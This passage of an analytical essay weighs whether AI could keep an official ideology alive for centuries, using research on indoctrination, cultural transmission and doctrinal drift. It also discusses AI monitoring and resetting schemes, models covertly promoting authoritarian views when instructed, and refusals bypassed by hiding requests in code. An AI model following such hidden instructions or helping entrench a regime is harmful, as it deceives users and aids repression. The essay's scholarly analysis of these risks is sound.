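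Persuading children may also have longer-lasting effects than persuading adults. If political attitudes form mostly in childhood, which scholars dispute, a child won over at ten may hold the official ideology for seventy years, whereas most of the effect of one conversation with an adult is gone within ten months.

### What schools have changed

Schools' effect on belief is hard to measure because governments that rewrite textbooks usually change many other things at the same time. The best studies use reforms that reached some places before others.

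China introduced new high school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of shaping students' beliefs. Provinces switched in different years, always starting with the students who entered that year, so two people a year apart at the same school could study different books. In *Curriculum and Ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They measured the difference in attitudes between neighbouring year groups in provinces that had just switched, then subtracted the difference between the same year groups elsewhere. This removes the effects of both lasting differences between provinces and nationwide trends.

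Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The shifts were around 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. A shift in the middle of that range would move an average student up about six places among 100 students ranked by their answers. On the typical question, the books persuaded 8 per cent of the students who would not otherwise have held the government's view. On more than a quarter of the questions, they persuaded more than 20 per cent.

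The books had no clear effect on national identity and, if anything, moved students' attitudes to protecting the environment away from the government's position. This is some evidence that students were not just repeating the official line, since they presumably knew what it was on the environment too. Their behaviour changed less than their opinions. They bought fewer stocks and bonds but were not significantly more active in politics.

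The study compares new official textbooks with old ones, so it shows only what a better textbook adds. The effect of a whole Chinese education could be much larger.

Childhood indoctrination can outlast the regime that carried it out. In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 in which about 5,300 Germans answered questions about Jews. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, out of seven, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. About 10 per cent of people born in the 1930s did so. After adjusting for education and other differences, Voigtländer and Voth estimated that the rate was 5.8 percentage points higher in this group than among everyone else, whose rate was 3.6 per cent. The youngest in the group were six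 when the Nazi regime fell, and they had since lived for half a century under governments that rejected Nazism.

Nazi teaching had the most effect where people already agreed with it. Anti-Semitism increased most in towns where anti-Semitic parties had done well in elections between 1890 and 1912. The increase did not depend on how many radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members a town had. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organisations caused most of it, but they could not compare towns with and without them because nearly every child went through them. In towns where the Nazi-era generation had an unusually large share of extremists, even people born after 1975 were more anti-Semitic than the old election results would predict, so families seem to have passed down some of what the schools taught.

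That is a much longer-lasting effect than any AI trial has found, but it falls well short of a committed population. Nine in ten people born in the 1930s did not meet the standard, though it was a strict one, and the questions covered only anti-Semitism, not loyalty to the whole ideology. The survey may also understate how well the teaching worked, because an ideology that demands sacrifice can lose its most committed believers. Men born in the 1920s were no more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites, and Voigtländer and Voth think this is because so many of the fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died.

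The evidence on religion comes from a reform in West Germany, where most schools used to require religious education. Pupils who stayed to the end received roughly 1,000 hours of it, about the same as a daily 14-minute session with an AI over twelve years. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven states began letting families choose an ethics course instead. In *Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?*, Arold, Woessmann and Zierow (2024) used three surveys covering up to 58,000 adults to compare people who started school before and after the change.

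The reform lowered the share of adults who call themselves religious by 2.9 percentage points, from an average of about 52 per cent. It also reduced prayer, churchgoing and church membership. These figures cover everyone who started school after the reform, including children who stayed in religious classes, so the effect on those who switched was presumably larger. Most of the change happened in Catholic areas. Arold and colleagues found no effect on trust, volunteering or political views, perhaps because the ethics course taught those values equally well.

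The churches had themselves pushed for a compulsory alternative because growing numbers of pupils were dropping religious education to get free time. A dictatorship could forbid pupils to drop the class, but it would then be teaching children who didn't want to be there.

### Parents and the rest of society

Children also learn from their families, whose teaching the state does not write. In 2001 the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier published a model of how beliefs pass from parents to children, which both Cantoni and colleagues and Voigtländer and Voth cite. Parents first try to pass on their own belief, and succeed with probability *h*. If they fail, the child copies somebody from outside the family, chosen at random. If *q* is the share of believers in society, the chance that a believing couple's child will believe is

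P = *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*

Suppose parents pass on their belief six times in ten, and the remaining children copy an adult chosen at random. Then 96 per cent of believers' children will believe if nine adults in ten do, compared with 64 per cent if only one adult in ten does.

Bisin and Verdier add that parents choose how much effort to put into passing on their creed. Believers surrounded by other believers can do less, because their children will probably pick up the creed anyway. Parents in a minority have to work at it, which helps small minorities survive for a very long time. The German-Americans Fouka studied fit this pattern, since they reacted most strongly to the language bans where they had few German neighbours.

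An AI tutor could change the second half of the formula, because a child whose parents had failed to persuade her would learn from the state's tutor instead of a random neighbour. Suppose the tutor wins over 98 per cent of such children. If believing and unbelieving parents pass on their views equally well and have equally large families, the share of believers will eventually settle at 98 per cent, whatever it was at the start. If unbelieving parents try harder and succeed nine times in ten, it will settle at about 92 per cent.

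So even an almost perfect tutor would leave a lasting minority of unbelievers, unless the state could also stop their parents from teaching them.

### Teachers with something to lose

An AI tutor may also be a less convincing teacher than a devout parent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2009 that people are more likely to adopt a belief from someone who acts in ways that would be against his interests if he did not hold it. He calls such behaviour a *credibility-enhancing display*. Someone who eats a blue mushroom, for example, gives better evidence that he thinks it is safe than someone who only says so. A priest who gives up marriage or a mother who fasts gives a child the same kind of evidence of religious belief.

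Several surveys link these displays to lasting faith. *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, by Jackson, Yam and colleagues, reports that people who saw more of the displays in childhood are more religious as adults. Even among people who later gave up their religion, those who had seen more of the displays stayed longer. But parents who make sacrifices for their faith usually encourage it in other ways too, so the displays may not be the cause.

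Jackson and colleagues studied robot preachers to separate the effect of a sermon from the effect of the person giving it. A robot called Mindar has preached at the Kodaiji Temple in Kyoto since 2019. The researchers gave 1,000 yen to each of 398 visitors as they left either Mindar's hall or the building where a human priest preached, and let them donate any part of it to the temple. Mindar's audience gave less. The visitors had not been randomly assigned to a preacher, and the two sermons were different, so the researchers ran a second experiment in a Taoist temple in Singapore. They randomly assigned people there to hear the same sermon from a robot or a human. The science magazine Cosmos reports that, among the 239 visitors, those who heard the robot found the preacher slightly less credible and gave less of their money. In a third experiment, 274 American Christians all read a sermon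 that Jackson had written, and those who believed an AI had written it found it less credible.

The differences seem to have been small, and Mindar is a poor stand-in for a modern AI. It recites the same 25-minute sermon every time, whereas an AI tutor could discuss a child's own doubts. The third experiment also suggests that part of the problem is that people do not think machines have minds. Children who grow up talking to AI every day may think differently.

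Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026) surveyed 695 American adults for *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* and found that the more religious ones asked chatbots for moral advice more often, apparently mainly because they ask everyone for moral advice more often. This is a correlation, and asking a chatbot what to do is different from believing in God because of what a chatbot says. The finding could also worry a church, because members who are used to asking for advice may ask a chatbot that the church does not control.

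An AI tutor cannot easily make sacrifices for a creed, since it has no marriage to give up and never goes hungry. It could tell children about people who did, but stories of martyrs are easy to invent, and a child who finds out that one was false may doubt the rest. It would be more promising to have the AI explain the creed and human teachers set the example. The state would still need many adults who believe the creed enough to suffer for it. If it rewarded them with promotions, the rewards would make up for what they had given up, and children would have less reason to take their sacrifices seriously.

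### A group that keeps its children

The Amish, a Christian group who travel by horse and buggy, pass on their way of life without AI. About 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, according to Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026*, and the number doubles roughly every 20 years. At least 85 per cent of their children join the church as young adults, and very few outsiders convert.

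High birth rates do much to sustain the Amish. An Amish couple has five or more children on average. If five grow up and 85 per cent of them join, two parents are replaced by more than four members. The community could lose three of every five children and still not shrink. If couples had only two children and 85 per cent joined, it would shrink to a fifth of its size after ten generations.

The German reform suggests that faith and family size can fall together. Arold and colleagues estimate that people who started school after it had 0.09 fewer children each, compared with an average of 1.4, and suggest this may be because they also worked longer hours. Whatever the reason, when a creed's less devout members have smaller families, its most committed families raise a larger share of the next generation, which helps somewhat to sustain the creed.

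No group can rely on large families forever. Doubling every 20 years for a thousand years would multiply the Amish population about a quadrillion times. At some point births must fall to about two per couple, and then a group can maintain its size only by retaining members and converting outsiders.

Separation from outsiders also helps. Elizabethtown College lists rural isolation among the reasons the Amish start new settlements. Separation keeps other ways of life at a distance, and young people who do not join can leave for the society outside, taking their doubts with them. In a country with an official creed, unbelievers would stay on as neighbours, colleagues and parents unless the state let them emigrate, and East Germany's experience in 1989 suggests that emigration can grow beyond the state's control.

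The Amish also live inside a larger country that defends them and runs most of the economy around them, so they need no diplomats or spies. A state needs both, and it would have to deal with the 15 per cent of each generation it lost.

### When losses are steady

A creed can survive losing believers every year if the state keeps winning some back. If a share *d* of believers lapses each year and a share *r* of unbelievers joins or returns, the two flows balance when believers make up *r*/(*r* + *d*) of the population. For example, if 1 per cent of believers lapse and 9 per cent of unbelievers join or return each year, belief settles at 90 per cent and can stay there indefinitely.

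The balance is fairly robust. If either the lapse rate doubled to 2 per cent or the return rate halved, belief would settle at 82 per cent. Belief would also recover by itself after a bad year. At the original rates, a tenth of any gap closes each year, so if a scandal cut belief from 90 per cent to 45, it would be back above 85 in about 21 years.

If lapsed believers never returned, the same loss of 1 per cent a year would leave only 37 per cent of the original believers after a century, and the creed would eventually die out. A creed that kept 90 per cent of believers' children in each generation, and won nobody else's, would have 35 per cent of its original share after ten generations. To keep nine in ten people as believers at that retention rate, the state would also have to win over nine in ten of the unbelievers' children. This is why unbelieving parents matter so much, and why the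 Amish retention rate of 85 per cent would not sustain a creed across a whole country with small families and few converts.

People do not make up their minds independently, because they watch the same broadcasts, fight in the same wars and hear the same rumours. If they decided independently, chance would hardly affect a large population. In the imaginary country, it would typically move the number of believers by only about 950 either way.

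### When something hits everyone at once

Repeated persuasion can repair the damage from a scandal only if the state survives it and still wants to do the persuading. A lost war, a coup or a ruler who abandons the creed could end the whole programme. The useful number here is the *hazard rate*, the chance per year that something which has lasted so far comes to an end. If the hazard rate stays constant, the chances of survival are:

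| Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 37% | Less than 0.01% | Practically none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Practically none |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | Practically none |
| 7 in 10 million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

Keeping the yearly hazard down to 1 in 1,000 is already hard, because that figure has to cover every possible cause of failure. Ten unrelated dangers, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, are enough to reach it. For an even chance of lasting the million years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think feasible, the total yearly hazard must be below about 7 in 10 million.

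But the hazard rate need not stay constant. MacAskill's government, which uses ten secure years to prepare for the next twenty, in effect lowers its hazard rate. If the rate started at 1 in 1,000 a year and halved every century, the creed would have an 82 per cent chance of never ending. This is the best reply to the view that everything must fail eventually. That reply holds only if the rate keeps falling towards zero. If some danger that the state could not remove kept the rate at 1 in 100,000 a year, the creed's chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

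The historical record is too short to show which of these is right. If no failure has been seen in *n* years of observation, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly hazard is below about 3/*n*. Showing that AI-run creeds have a yearly hazard below 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 years of experience with them, added up across countries, without a single collapse. Showing a hazard below 7 in 10 million would take more than four million years. Anyone who claims that a creed could last that long has to argue from how the system works rather than from its track record.

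AI might reduce the steady losses but make shared failures more likely. Millions of parents, priests and teachers make different mistakes, and each person's mistakes affect only the few children they teach. If one AI taught every child in the imaginary country, a flaw that made its lessons unconvincing would affect the whole generation, and the state might not notice until the children grew up. Ten years of such lessons would produce about 1.7 million badly taught adults, a sixth of the total. The state could spread the risk by using several different AIs, but then children would probably learn slightly different versions of the creed.

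## Changes in the doctrine and in those who run the system

Premise 8 is that the doctrine and the people who run the system do not change. Even an AI that taught every child perfectly would pass on a different doctrine as soon as its operators changed the lessons. To test the premise, we need to be able to tell when a doctrine has changed, which is hard because people can keep its words but apply them differently.

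### Old words, new meanings

Medieval church councils condemned usury, which meant charging a borrower anything beyond the sum lent. Over several centuries, theologians came to accept that a lender could charge for a loss, a missed profit or the risk of not being repaid. Pope Benedict XIV repeated in 1745 that charging for the loan itself was a sin, but he allowed payment on separate grounds like these. Catholic law now requires people who manage church property to pay loan interest on time. The Church never withdrew its condemnation of usury, but it accepts ordinary bank loans that a medieval confessor would have called sinful.

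Whether this was drift depends on the purpose of the original rule. If the purpose was to stop the rich from exploiting people in need, the Church may only have applied an old principle to a new economy, in which lenders do give up other profits. If it was to prevent money from ever earning money, the exceptions have in effect abolished the rule. Medieval theologians gave both kinds of reason, and nobody can now ask them which mattered more.

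The Chinese Communist Party changed its doctrine much faster. Until 1978 socialism in China meant state ownership, central planning and collective farms. In 1987 the party said China was only in the "primary stage" of socialism, which would last at least a century. In 1992 Deng Xiaoping argued that planning and markets were both just tools, and the party made a "socialist market economy" its goal. It opened membership to private entrepreneurs in 2002. Its constitution still names Marxism-Leninism and Mao Zedong Thought as guides.

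A ruler could try to preserve an ideology's text, its meaning, or people's loyalty to whoever interprets it. Keeping the text unchanged is easy, but it allows almost any change in practice. If China had kept the meaning of its ideology unchanged, its farms would have stayed collective, however badly they did. If a ruler preserves only loyalty to the interpreter, people may stay just as committed to the ideology while its content changes completely.

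Believers attached to a fixed doctrine can threaten whoever has the authority to interpret it. In the 1650s Patriarch Nikon changed Russian Orthodox ritual, including how many fingers people used to cross themselves. Those who refused became known as Old Believers, and thousands of them burned themselves to death rather than submit. A state that used AI to teach an exact doctrine might well face similar opposition if it later revised it. But if the state taught people only to trust the interpreter, they would have no reason to object when the interpreter changed the doctrine.

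### How an AI might guard the meaning

Written texts leave out much of what their writers thought. Nobody can work out from the Bible, for example, what its writers would have thought about new technologies. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes storing a mind instead. The founders of a creed could spend a long time discussing difficult cases with an AI, which would later rule on cases they had not foreseen. If engineers learn to emulate human brains in software, the founders could store copies of themselves, though each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others. Any stored mind would also preserve the founders' mistakes along with their insights.

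Even a perfect copy of an AI's mind could come to hold different values, because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its values if they are mixed up with the rest of its thinking. The concepts in a creed can also change. If a creed promises power to "the workers" and machines come to do nearly all the work, the AI would have to decide whether "the workers" now means the machines, the engineers who maintain them or the descendants of factory hands.

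For important decisions, the institution could therefore start a fresh copy of the original mind, with no later experience, and tell it only what it needs to know. After three centuries that might be a great deal, and the copy's verdict could depend on how someone summarised it. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest giving many copies different summaries, with the arguments in different orders, and then having them discuss the case. If the verdict depends on the order, something has probably gone wrong. It is also a warning sign if a less-informed copy hears an accurate summary of what a better-informed copy wants to do and is sure that this would break a rule meant to have no exceptions.

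A stored mind's judgment can depend heavily on how later events are summarized for it. On usury, for example, a stored thirteenth-century theologian would surely object if he heard only that the Church pays interest to banks, but he might not if he had first read five centuries of argument about risk and lost profit. The three authors accept that their procedure may remain somewhat arbitrary.

Majority votes among copies reduce random errors. If each copy has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a case and their errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies will be wrong in about one in 3,400 cases. But copies of one mind are likely to share its systematic errors, which voting does not correct.

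The institution could also regularly reset its AI systems to a state it has already tested. This suits routine work, but a system that forgets everything each day can't run a research programme or a long negotiation. Systems that need experience would have to keep it, while less experienced copies supervised and repeatedly tested them. The supervisors might not understand every decision, but they could block disastrous ones. The arguments used in the tests may change the testers' own values, and an AI might behave badly only in situations that nobody can simulate. Resetting and testing humans in this way would be seriously wrong, and doing it to AIs might be too, so an ideology that forbids cruelty might also forbid these safeguards.

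If an argument kept changing the values of any AI that considered it, the institution could build simple systems to recognise the argument and keep it away from other AIs. It could also stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress, so that no new dilemmas arose. A society that stopped technological progress too early might be unable to leave Earth before the planet became uninhabitable. Institutions that do allow philosophy might all end up with similar values, whatever values they started with. In that case, only creeds that refused some kinds of inquiry could stay distinct.

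Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to, though they admit they cannot identify and rule out every source. They are most confident about a civilisation that lasts for millions of years on Earth, because it could stagnate completely.

### Who could overrule the keeper

An institution of this kind would need many AI systems. It could give each one its own understanding of the creed, or make them all loyal to a central interpreter. *AGI and Lock-in* tentatively favours a central interpreter for complicated goals, because it can settle an unclear case once for all of them, whereas systems with separate understandings might diverge and come into conflict. A central interpreter is also a single point of failure. Using several interpreters that resolve their disagreements before issuing a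 ruling would reduce that risk.

Human rulers would have to decide whether to keep the power to overrule the AI interpreter. If they kept it, only their own decisions could change the doctrine, but a future leader could still reinterpret an AI-guarded Marxism as Deng Xiaoping reinterpreted the Marxism he inherited. If they gave it up, they would be bound by their present views even after changing their minds. Premise 8 is much more likely to hold in the second case, but most rulers would want to keep that power.

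None of these safeguards keeps citizens' beliefs from changing. A government cannot start a fresh copy of a citizen or reset her mind to what it was at eighteen. It can keep troubling arguments away from her, but that is ordinary censorship, which is harder to enforce on people than on software.

A perfectly preserved AI keeper would still help by comparing each generation's understanding of the doctrine with the first generation's. Human teachers compare their pupils' understanding with their own, so small shifts build up unnoticed. Suppose a creed has 100 points of doctrine, and each generation comes to read 1 per cent of the unchanged ones differently. After 40 generations, or about a thousand years, only about 67 points would keep their original meaning. The keeper could detect the shift early, but it would still have to persuade people to return to the old reading.

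AI could also restate old ideas in new words, which nobody in the Soviet Union had the authority to do after Stalin died. But each rewording would involve a little interpretation, and the institutions most afraid of gradual change in the doctrine would be the least willing to allow it.

### Rulers who believe their own reports

A ruler who never wants to change the official ideology may still ruin it by making decisions based on false information. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI could turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into their decisive advantage. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued against this view. Farrell explains in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be* (2023) that officials whose careers depend on statistics falsify them, and that an AI that learns from false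 statistics will be wrong too. Dictatorships also have fewer open critics to stop an AI's errors from reinforcing themselves.

An AI might find that villages with more political lessons report greater loyalty. If the officials who organise the lessons also write the reports, the correlation is weak evidence that the lessons work. But the AI may recommend more lessons, and the next reports will seem to confirm the recommendation.

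Farrell calls the essay's arguments plausibility claims and points to a test of a similar idea by the political scientist Eddie Yang. Yang scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese social media company had built to detect politically sensitive content. He reports in the abstract of *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI censorship becomes less accurate as repression increases, especially in political crises. People who censor themselves do not write the posts a censor's AI would need to learn from. According to Farrell, adding censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding uncensored Chinese posts from Twitter improved accuracy significantly.

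Nathan Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, doubts that foreign posts can close the gap. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026), he argues that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear abroad, so human censors still judge the ambiguous cases. But one of his examples suggests that the blind spot can be short-lived. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Discussion of the subject surged on Chinese platforms before censors suppressed it.

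Misleading a ruler about the country is also a much more serious failure than missing a new pun. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) is more relevant to that problem. It compared simple language models trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopaedia, with others trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia, and found that they linked very different adjectives to democracy, freedom and collective action. An AI trained only on censored text might repeat a ruler's own propaganda to him when he asked it for advice.

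The damage may be limited to politics. The political scientist Jennifer Pan told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that Chinese models perform really well in many domains. But problems can turn up in unexpected places. When she asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek about tickets for a section of the Great Wall, it deleted the whole conversation after Mao came up. Such an AI could probably help a government design bridges but might do a poor job of explaining the causes of a protest.

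Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that more capable models will not stop officials from distorting what they report. When leaders demand stability, local officials hide alarming reports, and when leaders demand vigilance, they invent threats. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned bank depositors' COVID health codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. When officials falsify data in these ways, the leadership sees precise figures and wrongly assumes they are accurate.

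This objection is strongest while people supply the data. The political scientist Molly Roberts told Truex that AI might let governments rely less on human agents with their own interests. If machines replaced the local officials, nobody would falsify reports to win a promotion. But citizens would still hide their views, which is the problem Yang studied.

AI advisers might also help rulers who have surrounded themselves with loyal but incompetent people. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses loyal advisers over competent ones and makes worse decisions. An AI could in principle be both loyal and competent, but only if the ruler gave it access to uncensored facts and was willing to hear them.

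LFC, a commenter on Farrell's post, reasonably objected that the Chinese Communist Party has ruled since 1949 without especially reliable information about what people think, helped by an elite that revolution and civil war had made cohesive. A regime can therefore survive poor information for decades, but over a thousand years the danger is greater, because a single disastrous war could end the regime.

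Accurate information also carries a risk for premise 8. A ruler who believes flattering reports sees no need to revise the creed. A well-informed ruler is less likely to cause a famine or a war by mistake, but may decide that the creed needs a new meaning. Deng toured factories in Japan in October 1978, two months before China's reforms began.

### Whether AI systems would obey

The tools of control are useful to a regime only if its AI systems follow orders. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States for authoritarian tendencies, defined as support for harming people when the authorities approve, submission to authority, and strong attachment to traditional norms. The tests were questionnaires designed for humans, fictional scenarios, and 1,000 realistic writing tasks, such as drafting a policy statement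 about Saudi Arabia's politics.

On the writing tasks, the models endorsed authoritarian views in only about 1 to 8 per cent of answers. Models from authoritarian countries did so no more often than the rest. When the researchers added a simple instruction to promote authoritarian views secretly, 15 of the 17 models endorsed them much more often. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, refused outright. The Russian model YandexGPT 5 hardly changed its answers, and the researchers do not know why.

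The test used single requests in English, and it measured what models wrote rather than whether they would help to arrest anyone. Many of the models were small, and the companies have since released stronger ones. The test also measured authoritarian attitudes in general, and a model that readily praises obedience might still explain a particular ideology badly.

Other tests suggest that refusals are an unreliable obstacle. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (2026), some leading models refused openly authoritarian requests, but all of them complied when the request was hidden in code. Models may even favour repressive governments without being told to. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to write criticism of governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about restrictive countries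 and 14 per cent about permissive ones.

An AI that obeys easily is useful to a ruler today but poorly suited to preserving a doctrine. A model that starts promoting authoritarian views because of one paragraph of instructions would probably start promoting something else if a rival or successor replaced that paragraph. To make the doctrine permanent, a ruler needs an AI that carries out his orders, ignores everyone else's, and refuses if a later ruler tells it to abandon the doctrine. The refusals of Claude Haiku 4.5 suggest that developers can make models resist some instructions. But Claude was resisting the people who controlled its instructions, and a ruler would fear that his own AI could resist him in the same way.

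### A regime that needs no believers

A regime served by loyal machines may not need to preserve belief in its ideology at all. Amodei writes, in a passage that Truex quotes, that present autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be. Loyal machines would have no such limits. Strikes would also lose their force. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that people whom the regime did not need could harm it only by acting against it, not by refusing to work, and that it could watch them closely enough to stop them.

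Such surveillance would be expensive at first. In 2022, renting hardware probably at least as powerful as a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, having an AI watch each of the imaginary country's ten million adults around the clock would cost about $880 billion a year. If the price of computing fell sixfold every decade, at the slow end of its past record, the cost would be about $4 billion a year after 30 years. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a dominant regime would need to watch people so closely, since it would mainly have to keep them from getting extremely destructive weapons or escaping into space.

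Belief would still matter while machines were taking over these jobs. Suppose the country has 100,000 soldiers, police and officials, and machines replace all but 500 engineers. The ruler can pay them lavishly and check on them constantly, but one engineer who loses faith might be able to disable the whole army. *AGI and Lock-in* identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control a dominant regime would need, since a single hack could do more damage when power is highly centralised.

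Even a fully automated regime might have reason to control ideas. If certain arguments could change the values of its AI systems, it would have to stop people from inventing or spreading them, whatever the public believed.

Automation could also end the official ideology. Rulers have used ideologies partly to convince soldiers and officials that the regime has a right to rule. A ruler whose machines obey him anyway could stop enforcing the doctrine and let schools teach something else. The regime would be more secure than any before it, but its ideology might disappear within a few generations because nobody in power needed it.

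Some rulers would want believers anyway, whether to save souls, as a church might, or to create a new kind of person, as a revolutionary might. They would still find it hard to persuade adults and raise believing children, but failure would no longer threaten their rule. A regime that nobody could overthrow could lose half its believers, change its methods and try again for as long as it liked. Belief might rise and fall for thousands of years under the same government.

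The creed might rule out some of the methods that could keep it stable. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that the act of faith is free by its very nature. A church that took this seriously could use AI to answer questions and teach anyone who wanted to learn, but not to make doubt impossible.
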